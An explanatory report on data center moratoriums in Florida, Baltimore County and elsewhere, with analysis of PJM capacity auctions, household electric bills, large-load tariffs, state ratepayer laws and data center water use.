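Governor Ron DeSantis signed Senate Bill 484, Florida's data center law, on May 7, 2026. The law shortens the confidentiality period for data center plans, protects other ratepayers from the cost of serving large data centers, and adds rules for water permits. According to North Port's summary, it also preserves local control of zoning and land use.

Cities have cited that last provision as support for moratoriums, but it may not exempt them from Senate Bill 180. A city could argue that the 2026 law should prevail because it is newer and deals specifically with data centers. A developer could answer that preserving local authority means leaving it as it was, including Senate Bill 180's limits. The letter to Putnam County relies on the 2026 law but acknowledges that local authority is "not unlimited."

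Local governments are also using definitions from Senate Bill 484. The law defines a large-scale data center as one at a single location with an expected monthly peak of at least 50 MW, measured as the highest average over any 15 minutes. Tampa Bay 28 reported that Lakeland's city attorney used the law's definition of "large load customers" to draft the city's moratorium. Walton County used the law's definitions in the text of a permanent, countywide prohibition with no variances. Such a change to a comprehensive plan is even more vulnerable under Senate Bill 180 than a temporary pause.

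The only public estimate puts Deep Park right at the threshold in the state definition, so a North Port rule that copied that figure might not cover the project.

### Birmingham and other approaches

Birmingham, Alabama, avoided North Port's problem by exempting projects already under way from the 180-day pause it adopted in March. Two projects were in permitting, and their developers had little reason to sue. Staff could concentrate on rules for later projects, but the moratorium did not help residents worried about either of these two.

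Exempting pending applications weakens a moratorium more when the pending project is very large. DeSoto County's planning commission recommended including pending rezonings in the county's moratorium, but county commissioners exempted them on their attorney's advice, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *DeSoto County approves data center moratorium*. The developer, DCIP Group, already had approval for 34 acres at a closed power plant and had applied to rezone more than 800 others. Its plan covers 1,300 acres, so the exemption covered most of the land residents were arguing about.

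Pasco County took the approach Petrow wanted. Its planning director said the Double Branch proposal was "inside this moratorium and cannot proceed," according to Tampa Bay Beacons' *Pasco unanimously passes moratorium on data centers* (2026). County staff counted 25 other counties and two cities in Florida that had adopted or were considering a pause, so a court ruling on how Senate Bill 180 applies to pending projects could affect many of them.

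Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, also received a warning from a developer, QLevr, that it might sue if the city put the company's project on hold. The council approved a one-year moratorium anyway in June, according to MPR News' *Inver Grove Heights approves one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026), and many residents said they were willing to have taxpayers cover the legal fees.

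## Using the pause to study: Baltimore County, Maryland

Baltimore County, Maryland, paused data centers in February 2026. No developer had formally applied to build one there, according to The BayNet (2026). The county council could therefore use the pause for a study, which it assigned to the county's Planning Board with a deadline of October 1. County staff presented a draft in July. On September 22, the council extended the pause by a year.

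Baltimore City, which the county nearly surrounds, has a separate government and its own pause. In May, the city council voted for a one-year moratorium on data centers of 10 MW or more, along with a nine-month study, according to Baltimore Fishbowl (2026). If the study takes the full nine months, the city will have about three months left to write rules.

### From Bill 54-24 to Bill 3-26

The county opened its zoning to data centers almost by accident. In 2024 it was trying to buy a former power plant site in Middle River for a park, and Councilman David Marks proposed letting the landowners keep about 30 acres for battery storage. His measure, Bill 54-24, which also covered data centers, passed 6–1. "No one was thinking about data centers," Marks later told The Banner, a Baltimore news site. Another council member, Julian Jones, said he had followed the council's custom of deferring to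 colleagues on zoning in their own districts.

The law allowed data centers only east of Pulaski Highway and south of Liberty Road, in parts of the county with many low-income and minority residents. Councilman Pat Young, who voted for it, told The BayNet that he had pictured "a 1990s data center". Late in 2025, residents of Woodlawn learned that a developer wanted to replace a vacant Social Security building with a 42-acre, 150 MW data center. The center could use about as much electricity as 125,000 average households.

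Young's Bill 3-26 passed unanimously on February 2. According to Moratorium Nation's *Maryland Moratoria* (2026), it stops the county from accepting or approving plans, zoning petitions and permits for data centers, retroactive to January 5, the day it was introduced. The backdating left developers little reason to rush in an application during the four weeks before the vote.

The pause would end 90 days after the council received the board's study, or on January 1, 2027, if that came sooner. A study delivered on October 1 would end the pause on December 30, giving the council three months to turn the findings into law, with an election during that time. The council was also due to grow from seven seats to nine in December, and three of its seven members were giving up their seats to run for county executive.

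The Woodlawn developer, labor unions and trade groups, including the Maryland Tech Council, asked for a shorter pause, The Banner reported. Councilman Izzy Patoka proposed ending it on August 30 but lost 5–2. Under the schedule the board later followed, the pause would have ended four days before the public hearing on the draft.

Patoka and Marks also introduced a bill to repeal the 2024 zoning. The BayNet described the repeal as part of the council's response, but in May WMAR-2 News' *We should have a say* still described the 2024 boundaries as current. Repeal would leave the county without a zoning rule on where data centers could go, and staff might have to decide which existing category data centers fit. In Loudoun County, Virginia, the zoning administrator once grouped them with office buildings, which let developers build them by right wherever office parks were allowed.

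### What the board had to find out

Howard County (2026), a neighbor that was considering its own pause, summarized the questions in Bill 3-26. Besides effects on the environment, public health and utilities, the board had to examine:

- average use of electricity and public water
- how data centers compare with other permitted uses of similar size
- tax revenue, property values, employment density and other economic benefits
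- what regulations the county should adopt, which could include a ban

The comparison with other uses is especially helpful for a site like Woodlawn, where the empty building will probably be put to a new use. The council needs to know how a data center's traffic, water use and tax payments would differ from those of a warehouse or new offices.

Staff from several county departments formed a working group and invited outside speakers, including Mike Turner and Faith Klareich. Turner, vice chair of Loudoun County's Board of Supervisors, said his county should never have allowed data centers by right. Klareich is a clean energy specialist who had served on Frederick County's data center workgroup. *Baltimore County's Interdepartmental Meetings on Data Centers*, in the local newsletter The Joy of Ptap, includes her account of the advice she gave.

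### The hearings and the draft

More than 50 people spoke to the board on May 21, before staff had presented any recommendations. Many warned about pollution, energy use and health. Joshua Long, a Woodlawn resident and organizer, said developers were choosing places like his, a largely Black community, where more people would suffer the effects. Other speakers wanted data centers confined to industrial zones, public reporting of each center's water and electricity use, and a plan to run them entirely on new renewable energy. State Delegate Sheila Ruth asked for communities to have an early say in any project, according to *Communities First, Not Big Tech*, a release from CCAN Action Fund, a climate group that helped organize a rally that day.

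Supporters also spoke. CBS News' *Baltimore County residents weigh in on potential data centers at public hearing* reported that one told the board the county should enjoy the benefits if it was "destined to suffer the cost". This argument is stronger for electric bills, which data centers outside the county can also affect, than for noise or diesel fumes, which stay close to the building.

On July 16, about 50 people filled the board's hearing room to watch staff present a 51-page draft, though the board took no comments that day. Staff found that data centers had already raised energy bills and would continue to do so for at least three years, according to WMAR-2 News' *Report on data centers in Baltimore County recommends strict regulations*. They put the noise of backup generators at up to 105 decibels and a center's possible water use at more than 500,000 gallons. The Banner (2026) and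 WMAR-2 News listed these recommendations:

- limit data centers mainly to industrial areas, and keep them off farmland and out of the county's designated rural area
- prohibit them within 750 feet of homes
- cap their noise at 55 decibels
- end by-right approval, and require an extra public meeting before a developer submits a concept plan
- have an administrative law judge review each project proposed in an overburdened or underserved community
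- require developers to show that utilities have enough capacity, minimize water use and sign agreements on reducing environmental harm
- deny them county financial incentives
- explore contracts under which developers would contribute to local priorities, such as job training

The recommendations for industrial zoning and an earlier public meeting match what people requested in May. Neither outlet listed a renewable energy requirement or public reporting of water and electricity use among the recommendations.

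Some of the numbers need more explanation before a council can adopt them. A 55-decibel cap is strict if inspectors measure at the generator and much looser if they measure at the nearest house. Klareich recommended at least 1,500 to 2,000 feet between a data center and a school, hospital or similar building, which is at least twice the distance the draft sets for homes. To choose between those distances, the council would need estimates of how loud a center would be at each.

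The proposed contracts may also conflict with state law. Klareich said that Maryland courts have tied community benefits to zoning decisions, so counties can't really negotiate them until a project has its zoning, site and permits. By then a county has lost most of its bargaining power. She suggested holding some of those talks earlier, with residents taking part, and linking the money to energy and water management instead of land use. The county's attorneys would need to check whether that would work.

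Danita Tolson of the Baltimore County NAACP called the draft a great start but wanted more research and a search for sites outside minority communities. Industrial zoning could make such sites harder to find, because poorer neighborhoods are often the closest to industrial land. The judge's review might stop a bad project in one of those neighborhoods, but it wouldn't make sites available elsewhere.

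On September 3, an overflow crowd told the board that it didn't want large data centers in the county at all, and about three dozen people protested outside beforehand, Baltimore Fishbowl reported. In the draft, staff had worked out how to regulate data centers, but many residents were still arguing about whether to allow them. Neighboring Harford County had banned them in June.

### Extending the pause before the report was due

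Marks announced on the day of the July presentation that he would seek another six months. He told The Banner that "a lame-duck council probably shouldn't be rushing through" such a complex issue. Seven of the nine Democratic candidates for the new council wanted a full year, and by September so did the bill's sponsors. *5 things to know about data centers in Baltimore County* (Bansil, 2026) reports that the one-year extension passed. The pause now runs through the end of 2027.

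Kelly Schulz, who heads the Maryland Tech Council, objected before the vote that members were acting without "the legitimate facts", because the board had not yet sent them its report. She told WMAR-2 News that they should answer residents' questions without a longer pause, or they would risk missing out on growth. Marks replied that the public needed more time to comment. He called the board's work "very comprehensive" but thought enacting it quickly would be a mistake.

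Schulz was right about the order of events, but it mattered less than she suggested. The draft had been public for two months, and the board had scheduled its own vote for September 17, so council members had a good idea of what the final report would say. They were waiting for the election, and a final report would not have changed its date. The length of the extension is harder to justify. Six months would have given the new council until about the end of June 2027, and Marks' stated reasons don't explain why the council needed twice as long.

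The extension also reduced the pressure to act. The 90-day clause had tied the end of the pause to the arrival of the study, and the council had to drop or change that clause to keep the pause going past December.

### What a useful study needs

Brookings, a Washington think tank, argued in July that moratoriums work only if officials use the time to gather data, share more information with the public, and bring legislators, companies and residents together. Otherwise a pause may quiet opponents for a while, but the same disputes are likely to return. Brookings' commentary is about moratoriums in general, and Baltimore County did better than its warning implies. The county held hearings and produced specific proposals. Charlotte also commissioned a report during its pause, so the two can be compared on what a study needs:

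| Requirement | Baltimore County | Charlotte |
|---|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance | Listed in Bill 3-26 | Broad topics: infrastructure capacity, noise and environmental concerns |
| Utility and developer data | Much of the material came from Loudoun County; no application to examine | Known impacts of data centers, with some environmental assessment specific to Charlotte |
| Budget and staff | County staff and guest speakers | City staff and an outside institute, with a consultant to follow |
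| Deadline | October 1 | August 22 for the study, November 5 for any rule changes |
| Duty to act | No deadline for the council except the end of the pause | Code changes only "if warranted" |

Both places were weakest on data. Brookings notes that estimates of data centers' effects vary greatly because analysts can't see the companies' own figures. A developer's application can fill some of that gap by describing the cooling system and the number of generators. Baltimore County paused before anyone had applied, which spared it North Port's legal risk but left it with no such documents for Woodlawn. For general questions, Loudoun's experience is a reasonable substitute, but the local electric and water utilities would have to answer specific ones, such as how much spare capacity a particular Baltimore County substation has.

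A 2026 bill in the Maryland General Assembly, as introduced, would require owners of proposed large data centers to file reports with state agencies and local planning and permitting offices.

A county can collect other useful data without any developer's help. Klareich urged counties to start monitoring air quality now, so they can later tell what a data center has added. The same goes for noise. On a visit to Loudoun County, someone in her group measured 88 decibels with a phone at a data center's fence, across the street from houses. The reading included traffic, and without an earlier measurement, nobody could say how much of the noise came from the data center.

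Good measurements cost money, and Howard County's analysts warned that their study might require temporary staff or consultants, depending on how technical it became. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, vetoed a statewide data center study in 2025, citing the cost of "expensive and labor intensive studies", but legislators overrode him that December, according to Wilson (2025). State agencies and the University of Maryland's business school were expected to finish the study by September 1, 2026, according to The BayNet's *Planning Commission Delays Action On Data Center Zoning In Charles County*. That was too late for Baltimore County's July draft, but the extension gives the new council time to use the results.

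Charlotte got help from the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization. The institute's report describes the known effects of data centers and what other local governments have done, but makes no direct recommendations for Charlotte's rules, according to the City of Charlotte. Leaving out recommendations can make a report easier for both sides to accept, but it leaves the harder work for later. A city task force still had to propose policies, and Charlotte plans to hire a consultant during the extension to write detailed requirements. Baltimore County's council, by contrast, already has a distance, a noise limit and a list of districts that it can vote on or amend.

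Even a thorough study may not lead to a prompt decision. A 20-member task force in Prince George's County, Maryland, produced a 460-page report in November 2025, and the following summer the county extended its pause by two years. A council could reduce that risk by setting a date in the moratorium for a vote on draft rules, and by requiring members to explain in writing why they reject any recommendation. A later council could still cancel the vote, but it would have to do so in public.

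## Electric bills: whether data centers raise them

Baltimore County's staff found in July 2026 that data centers had already raised energy bills, though no developer had yet applied to build one in the county. The county is on a power grid that covers all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and a data center anywhere on that grid can affect what county residents pay. The evidence that data centers have raised household bills is strong in that region but more mixed in the rest of the country. A large new customer can sometimes lower everyone else's rates.

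### How a data center affects other customers

A household's electric bill covers supply, meaning the electricity itself, and delivery over transmission lines, substations and local wires. A data center can change both parts.

Utilities often have to build lines and substations to serve a data center, and sometimes power plants too. They recover the cost from customers over decades, and regulators decide how much of it households pay. Customers can also pay for projects that serve data centers in another state. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel, the state agency that represents residential customers, argues in *Data center power demands drive record power auction prices* that Marylanders are paying hundreds of millions of dollars for transmission projects driven by data centers in Northern Virginia.

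A data center also uses energy every hour. Grid operators generally run the cheapest available plants first, so extra demand brings more expensive plants into use. In regional markets, the last plant they need usually sets the price for all of them. That plant often burns natural gas, so power prices can jump when gas becomes more expensive, even if no one has built a data center.

In many regions, customers pay separately for capacity, which is a power plant's promise to be available when demand is highest. Capacity prices can rise much faster than demand when supply is short, and most of the recent evidence that data centers raise electric bills comes from these prices.

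A data center can also lower rates, because much of a utility's spending stays the same however much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, or $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data center buys another 1 million megawatt-hours and the utility can supply them with existing equipment, the fixed cost falls to about $91 per megawatt-hour. If the utility must spend an extra $200 million a year on new equipment, the fixed cost rises to about $109. An extra $100 million a year would leave it unchanged. Whether other customers' rates rise or fall depends on how much spare capacity the utility has and how much of the new spending the data center covers.

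### From an auction price to dollars a month

PJM Interconnection runs the grid that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, including those in Baltimore County. It forecasts the region's peak demand and holds auctions to buy enough capacity to meet it, plus a reserve. Power plant owners offer capacity at various prices, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every accepted plant receives the same price, in dollars per megawatt per day.

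In July 2026, PJM held the auction for the year starting in June 2028. PJM (2026) reported a price of $325 per megawatt-day, the maximum that federal regulators allowed, and a total value of $16.4 billion. The auction still fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability target. PJM will therefore have less in reserve if plants fail during a heat wave, though blackouts aren't certain.

PJM divides the cost among utility territories according to their forecast peak demand, as Bruno (2026), in *Overview of RPM Cost Allocation*, explains. The companies that sell power to households then pass it on. For a typical home in Pepco's Maryland territory, near Washington, the People's Counsel estimated that a two-year rise in capacity prices would add $17.68 to the monthly bill. That figure implies that the home needs about 2.1 kilowatts of capacity. At the latest price, its monthly cost is:

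$325 ÷ 1,000 kilowatts × 2.1 kilowatts × 30.4 days = about $21

The table applies the same calculation to the last five auctions. The prices come from *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator. The prices without a cap come from the People's Counsel and, for the latest auction, Techstrong.it.

| Year starting in June | Price per MW-day | Monthly cost for this home | Price without the cap | Monthly cost without the cap |
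|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | $2 | – | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $17 | – | – |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $21 | $389 | $25 |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $21 | $530 | $34 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $21 | $554.72 | $35 |

These are regionwide prices, and some areas paid more. Pepco customers paid $49.49 in the first year, so their increase was smaller than the one in the table. In Baltimore Gas and Electric's territory, the auction price reached $466 in the second year because the grid around Baltimore could not import enough power. Credits for cheaper imported power lowered the cost there to $307.

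The result also depends on how an analyst divides the cost among customers. *Drivers of PJM's Capacity Market Price Surge* (Shenstone-Harris, Mattioda and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the 2025 price jump would add $10 a month for the average home in the District of Columbia. The People's Counsel's figures put the increase at about $14 a month for Pepco's customers in Maryland. The paper split the cost by total electricity use, which can understate the share of the cost owed by homes that run their air conditioners when demand peaks.

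Most household electric bills don't list capacity costs separately. In northern Illinois, these costs typically make up about 20 percent of the supply price that the utility ComEd charges, according to Citizens Utility Board (2026), a consumer group.

### What PJM's market monitor attributes to data centers

Monitoring Analytics, an independent company that checks PJM's markets for problems, estimates data centers' effect by comparing each auction's results with and without their demand. Its president, Joseph Bowring, attributed $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the July auction's cost to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over four auctions, the amount attributed to data centers was $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of the cost. If the Pepco household's capacity cost fell by 38 percent without data centers, the household would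 save about $8 a month.

Data centers raised the price of capacity much more than they raised the amount PJM bought. In the auction for the year starting in June 2026, including large new customers raised the total cost by 82 percent but the capacity purchased by only 0.7 percent, according to Lahvis and colleagues. Almost all the extra money therefore went to capacity that PJM would have bought anyway. High prices should eventually attract new plants, but permits, grid connections and equipment can take years. The July 2026 auction drew only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades.

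The price cap also limits how much data centers raise costs. For the year starting in June 2027, large new customers raised the cost by 65.5 percent with the cap, but would have raised it by 283 percent without it. The cap covers one more auction, for the year starting in June 2029. After that, households could face the full increase unless PJM and federal regulators extend the cap or change the market.

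Besides data centers, two PJM decisions contributed to the price jump in the auction for 2025, according to monitor's estimates cited by Shenstone-Harris and colleagues. PJM began giving many plants, especially gas and solar, credit for less capacity, which added $4.4 billion. It also left out of the auction two power plants near Baltimore that it was paying to stay open, which added $4.3 billion. The monitor's comparison for large new customers works out to about $9.3 billion for the same auction.

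Those three estimates add up to $18 billion, but the whole auction cost $14.7 billion. They overlap because each measures how much lower the cost would have been without one cause. In a tight market, adding supply or removing demand can bring the price down sharply, so the same dollars can be counted in several estimates. The monitor's figure is therefore good for estimating what bills would have been without data centers, but it doesn't show that PJM's rules or slow construction had no effect.

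The research firm SemiAnalysis puts most of the blame on PJM. Its paper *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), based on a rebuilt version of PJM's main planning model, estimates that errors in the model would cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. Even if the paper is right about the model, the monitor's finding could still hold, because an error that makes supply look scarcer costs more when demand is growing quickly.

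### Paying for data centers that may never open

PJM buys capacity at auction for the demand it expects, including demand from data centers not yet built. If a developer cancels a project after the auction, customers may already have committed to pay for capacity to serve it. Developers often ask several utilities for power while they choose a site, so forecasters can struggle to tell how many projects are real.

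Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*, reported in November 2026 that state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor had asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centers from the forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily. But if PJM removed every planned data center, it could buy too little capacity, because some will open and need power.

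### How much of the whole bill is at stake

Data centers account for a much larger share of capacity costs than of household bills. Existing and expected data centers accounted for 9 percent of PJM's wholesale power price from January through July 2026, or $10.48 per megawatt-hour, according to Utility Dive's (2026) account of the monitor's report. For a household using 875 kilowatt-hours a month, that comes to about $9 a month if suppliers pass the cost on evenly. The estimate covers only capacity costs, not any effect on energy prices or transmission.

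The wholesale price rose $36.96 per megawatt-hour from the same months of 2025, to $116.53. The $10.48 that data centers added to capacity costs would explain only 28 percent of that increase, even if they had added nothing the year before.

Energy also drove much of the previous year's rise. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) shows that the total wholesale price rose from $55.52 per megawatt-hour in 2024 to $82.67 in 2025. Capacity's share of the price grew from 6.5 to 15.8 percent, according to Lahvis and colleagues, so it accounted for only about a third of the increase. Data centers contributed to the rest by using more energy, but so did fuel prices and weather, and the monitor's capacity estimates can't be used to separate these effects.

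### Why other studies find lower prices

Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, compared electricity prices across states from 2019 to 2024 and found that growth in electricity use often coincided with lower average prices. This is consistent with the fixed-cost example for utilities with equipment to spare, and it is evidence against the claim that every data center raises bills.

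The results depend heavily on the years studied. The data end before June 2025, when PJM's capacity price jumped. A utility that had spare capacity in 2020 could also have none in 2026, so the earlier pattern may not continue.

The average price can also fall without any household paying less. Large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes because they use power steadily and need fewer local wires. If homes pay 16 cents, a new data center pays 8, and the data center uses as much electricity as all the homes combined, the average is 12 cents even though homes still pay 16. Predicting household bills from a state average therefore requires checking residential prices separately.

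Utilities and regulators use cost-of-service studies to compare the estimated cost of serving each group of customers with what that group pays. Virginia's legislative auditors made this comparison in 2024 and found that data centers were paying their full share under existing rates. They also projected that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion Energy household's costs by 2040, before inflation. Data centers can pay their full share and still raise other customers' bills because their demand can increase the cost of serving everyone.

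| Evidence | What analysts compared | Finding | What it can't tell a household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market monitor, four auctions | Auctions with and without data center demand | Data centers caused 46% of capacity costs | The effect on energy and transmission costs |
| Market monitor, January–July 2026 | Data centers' capacity costs and the wholesale price | 9% of the wholesale price | How regulators and suppliers pass it on |
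| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | State prices from 2019 to 2024 | Growth in use often went with lower average prices | What happened after capacity prices jumped |
| Virginia's legislative auditors | Costs and payments by customer group, then projected costs | Full share paid in 2024; $14–$37 more a month by 2040 | Whether the forecast demand will appear |

The monitor's work is the most relevant for a household in PJM in 2026 because it measures that market at current prices. It is of little use for a county in a region without a capacity auction, where the utility's building plans and spare capacity matter more.

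### Large-load tariffs and minimum payments

A large-load tariff sets special prices and contract terms for very large electricity users. It addresses the risk that a utility will build for a data center that closes early or uses much less power than it requested. The utility may require a deposit, a long contract, a minimum monthly payment and a fee for leaving early.

Ohio's utility commission approved a data center tariff for AEP Ohio, which serves the Columbus area, in July 2025. A new data center larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it reserves, for up to 12 years. If it reserves 100 MW but uses only 50 MW, it still pays for 85 MW.

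AEP Ohio's list of prospective data center demand then fell from about 30,000 MW to 13,000 MW. This early result is encouraging because it suggests that developers dropped requests they weren't prepared to pay for, and a utility with a more realistic list is less likely to overbuild. But it doesn't show that household bills fell, and some of the lost projects may have been real ones that moved elsewhere.

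Tariffs like this work best for costs that the utility can trace to one customer, such as a substation. The tariffs don't stop that customer's demand from raising the regional capacity price, which other customers pay too. Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House in March 2026 to protect consumers from price increases caused by their data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies couldn't keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He proposed requiring data centers to arrange their own power supply, with a separate auction and 15-year contracts for those that couldn't.

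### Bringing their own power

A data center that builds a power plant on its site draws less power from the grid, though turbines or generators can pollute the air nearby. The plant has to be new to help other customers much. If a data center buys the output of an existing nuclear plant, the rest of the region loses that supply and must replace it.

Even with a new power plant, a data center may raise costs for other customers. It may use the grid for backup, which requires lines and reserves, and a gas plant competes with other buyers for fuel.

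Data centers can also agree to use less grid power during shortages. Lahvis and colleagues cite a March 2026 study by Yury Dvorkin and Abraham Silverman, which found that PJM's total system costs could be $15 billion to $16 billion a year lower if data centers connected on these terms than if all of them were guaranteed full service. The savings depend on whether data centers cut back when asked.

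In July 2026, PJM proposed combining the two approaches. New large customers that weren't in its latest forecast would have to bring new capacity or accept power interruptions during a shortage, and PJM would stop buying capacity for those that chose interruptions. The proposal could keep later projects from raising the auction price, but it needs approval from federal regulators and wouldn't remove the data centers already in the forecast.

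PJM also planned a special auction to fill its existing shortage. It said the plan's success would depend on states protecting their retail customers from the costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

### What the 2026 state laws require

South Dakota's law is among the broadest. It makes data centers pay all costs of supplying them with electricity and forbids utilities from raising residential rates to cover those costs, according to *New data center legislation roundup, April 2026* (Thompson and Richesin, 2026). Regulators will still have to decide which costs a data center caused. This is easy for the data center's own substation but much harder for a transmission line shared with thousands of other customers.

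New Jersey's law is more closely tied to PJM's shortage. Lahvis and colleagues explain that it aims to let the state order power cuts for particular large customers in an emergency, because PJM can't do so on its own. The law also lets data centers offset their demand by paying other customers to use less when supplies are tight.

Pennsylvania has enacted requirements that data centers fund their own energy infrastructure, and Florida, Oklahoma and Tennessee have also passed laws to protect ratepayers, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The firm also reports that a federal Ratepayer Protection Act advanced out of committee.

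New York's legislature passed a bill in June that would put large data centers in their own rate class and charge them for any increase they cause in power prices. Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto it. Her July executive order is less strict on this point, directing the state to consider a fund that could collect upfront payments from data centers for grid improvements and insure against canceled projects, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026).

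Most of these measures are too new to judge by household bills. Regulators may need months to write the rules, and a law that covers only new customers won't change what a utility already charges existing ones. AEP Ohio's experience suggests that a useful early check is whether developers withdraw requests or post deposits. A later check is whether residential customers pay for any equipment that a canceled project left behind.

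### What a town's pause can change

A pause by one town is unlikely to lower its residents' electric bills noticeably. The data center proposed for Woodlawn, in Baltimore County, would need 150 MW. Even if PJM had included the project in its forecast and the county's pause had removed it, the July auction would still have been 6,681 MW short, and the price would almost certainly have stayed at the cap. Maryland as a whole has little protection from data center growth in neighboring states. In *Data center power demands again drive record power auction prices* (2025), Maryland's People's Counsel blamed data centers for high capacity costs but noted that "hardly any" of them were in the state.

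Many pauses together could have a larger effect, but only if they remove projects that forecasters had counted and those projects don't move elsewhere on the same grid. Miklian found that more than half of the counties with a restriction had no recorded project that a pause could have removed.

A moratorium can also keep electric bills from falling. If a utility has spare capacity and a data center would pay well above the cost of serving it, other customers lose that contribution to shared costs when the project goes elsewhere. Officials can ask the utility how much spare capacity it has, what any upgrades would cost and what the minimum payment is in the proposed contract. If the utility won't release those figures, the town has little basis for telling residents whether the data center would raise or lower their bills.

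A town that owns its electric utility can set its own terms for large customers. Lakeland, Florida, for example, could use its pause to write a tariff with deposits and minimum payments before a 50 MW customer arrives. A town served by an investor-owned company must persuade the state commission to set such terms. It can usually submit evidence when the commission considers new rates, and a pause gives it time to prepare that evidence, but the commission's schedule may not match the end of the moratorium.

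## Water: how much a data center uses and where it matters

A town usually has more control over a data center's water use than over its effect on electric bills, because the data center typically buys its water from a local utility. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly all large commercial data centers in the United States get their water from public systems, and that it is mostly drinking water. On a hot day, one 50 MW data center may evaporate hundreds of thousands of gallons, while another of the same size uses almost none for cooling.

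### How the cooling works

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which the cooling system must carry outdoors. Inside the building, fans or liquid-filled pipes take heat away from the servers. The pipes form a closed loop that recirculates the same liquid and needs little topping up.

Data centers use most of their water to remove that heat from the building. In an evaporative system, warm water flows through a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries heat away, so the operator has to keep adding water. An air-cooled, or "dry," system works like a car radiator, with fans blowing outside air across hot pipes. It uses no water but needs more electricity, especially in hot weather. Many newer data centers combine the two methods, using air for most of the year and evaporating water only on the hottest days.

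A developer that promises a "closed loop" may therefore be referring only to the pipes inside the building. Han and colleagues describe an Indiana data center that recirculates the same water past its servers but has also secured 8 million gallons a day, mainly for evaporative cooling in extreme heat. Officials can learn more by asking how the heat leaves the building. Google has addressed this by promising closed loops with air cooling at its new data centers, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

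Cooling a data center with less water takes more electricity. Technology companies report that water-cooled data centers can use 25 to 35 percent less electricity than air-cooled ones, especially in summer. Over a whole year the gap can be smaller. Han and colleagues compared two Nevada data centers with the same owner, and the one that mostly avoided evaporative cooling used 6 to 10 percent more electricity for the same computing. The summer gap matters more for electric bills, because power companies need enough capacity for the hours of highest demand.

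### Water taken and water lost

Withdrawal is all the water a data center takes in, and consumption is the part that doesn't go back, mostly because it evaporates. The rest goes into the sewer, and a treatment plant can return it to a river for the next town to use. Data centers consume 70 to 90 percent of what they withdraw, while homes consume 5 to 15 percent. A data center can therefore leave much less water for people downstream than a neighborhood that withdraws the same amount.

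The power plants that supply data centers also consume water. Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group, gives national averages of 95 gallons per megawatt-hour at data centers, 238 at gas plants and 409 at coal plants. At those rates, a 50 MW data center running around the clock would consume 114,000 gallons a day on site, and gas plants supplying all its power would consume another 286,000. Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026) reports that gas plants in Texas consumed 56 billion gallons in 2024. But power plants mostly use untreated water, often from another area, so adding their use to a data center's doesn't help a town judge whether its own water system can supply the data center.

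Air cooling shifts some water use from the data center to power plants, but this doesn't necessarily cancel the savings. If air cooling raised the 50 MW site's electricity use by 10 percent, gas plants would consume about 29,000 more gallons of water a day, compared with the 114,000 gallons an average site consumes.

### An upper limit for a 50 MW site

Physics limits how much water a site needs to get rid of its own heat. Evaporating one cubic meter of water carries off about 0.68 megawatt-hours. A 50 MW site at full power produces 1,200 megawatt-hours of heat a day, so removing all of it by evaporation takes:

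1,200 ÷ 0.68 = about 1,760 cubic meters, or 465,000 gallons, a day

If three-quarters of the water evaporates, which is typical, the site has to withdraw about 620,000 gallons. Some systems spray water into the outside air before it reaches the servers. They can exceed these figures on very hot days because they have to cool the hot air as well.

Most data centers average much less over a year because they use air for at least some of their cooling. Microsoft (2026) reports using 0.27 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2025. TechRadar's *Amazon reveals exactly how much water its data centers used last year* gives 0.12 for Amazon and 1.15 for Google. Han and colleagues calculated a 2024 average of 0.65 for seven companies that rent data center space to other businesses. The table applies these rates to a 50 MW site, assuming all its electricity is used for computing. The acreage column assumes four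 feet of irrigation a year, a plausible amount for grass or crops in a desert.

| Rate applied to a 50 MW site | Liters per kWh | Gallons a day, yearly average | Acres the water could irrigate | Source of rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All heat removed by evaporation | 1.47 | 465,000 | 130 | Calculation above |
| Google | 1.15 | 365,000 | 102 | TechRadar |
| Rented data center space | 0.65 | 206,000 | 58 | Han and colleagues |
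| Microsoft | 0.27 | 86,000 | 24 | Microsoft |
| Amazon | 0.12 | 38,000 | 11 | TechRadar |

At Google's rate, the site would use about as much water as a desert golf course with 100 irrigated acres, and at Microsoft's rate a quarter as much. Even at the upper limit, it would use no more than a farm covering a fifth of a square mile. The two companies' rates are company-wide averages, and a single site can be far above or below them.

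Combining closed loops with air cooling can reduce water use further. The developer of a very large campus in Abilene, Texas, told Inside Climate News that the site used 20 gallons a minute in one month, of the 500 the city had offered (*Texas Data Center Developers Play Offense on Water*). That is 28,800 gallons a day, with three of eight buildings running. Microsoft's *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025) estimates that a design with no evaporation saves 125,000 cubic meters a year at each facility, or about 90,000 gallons a day.

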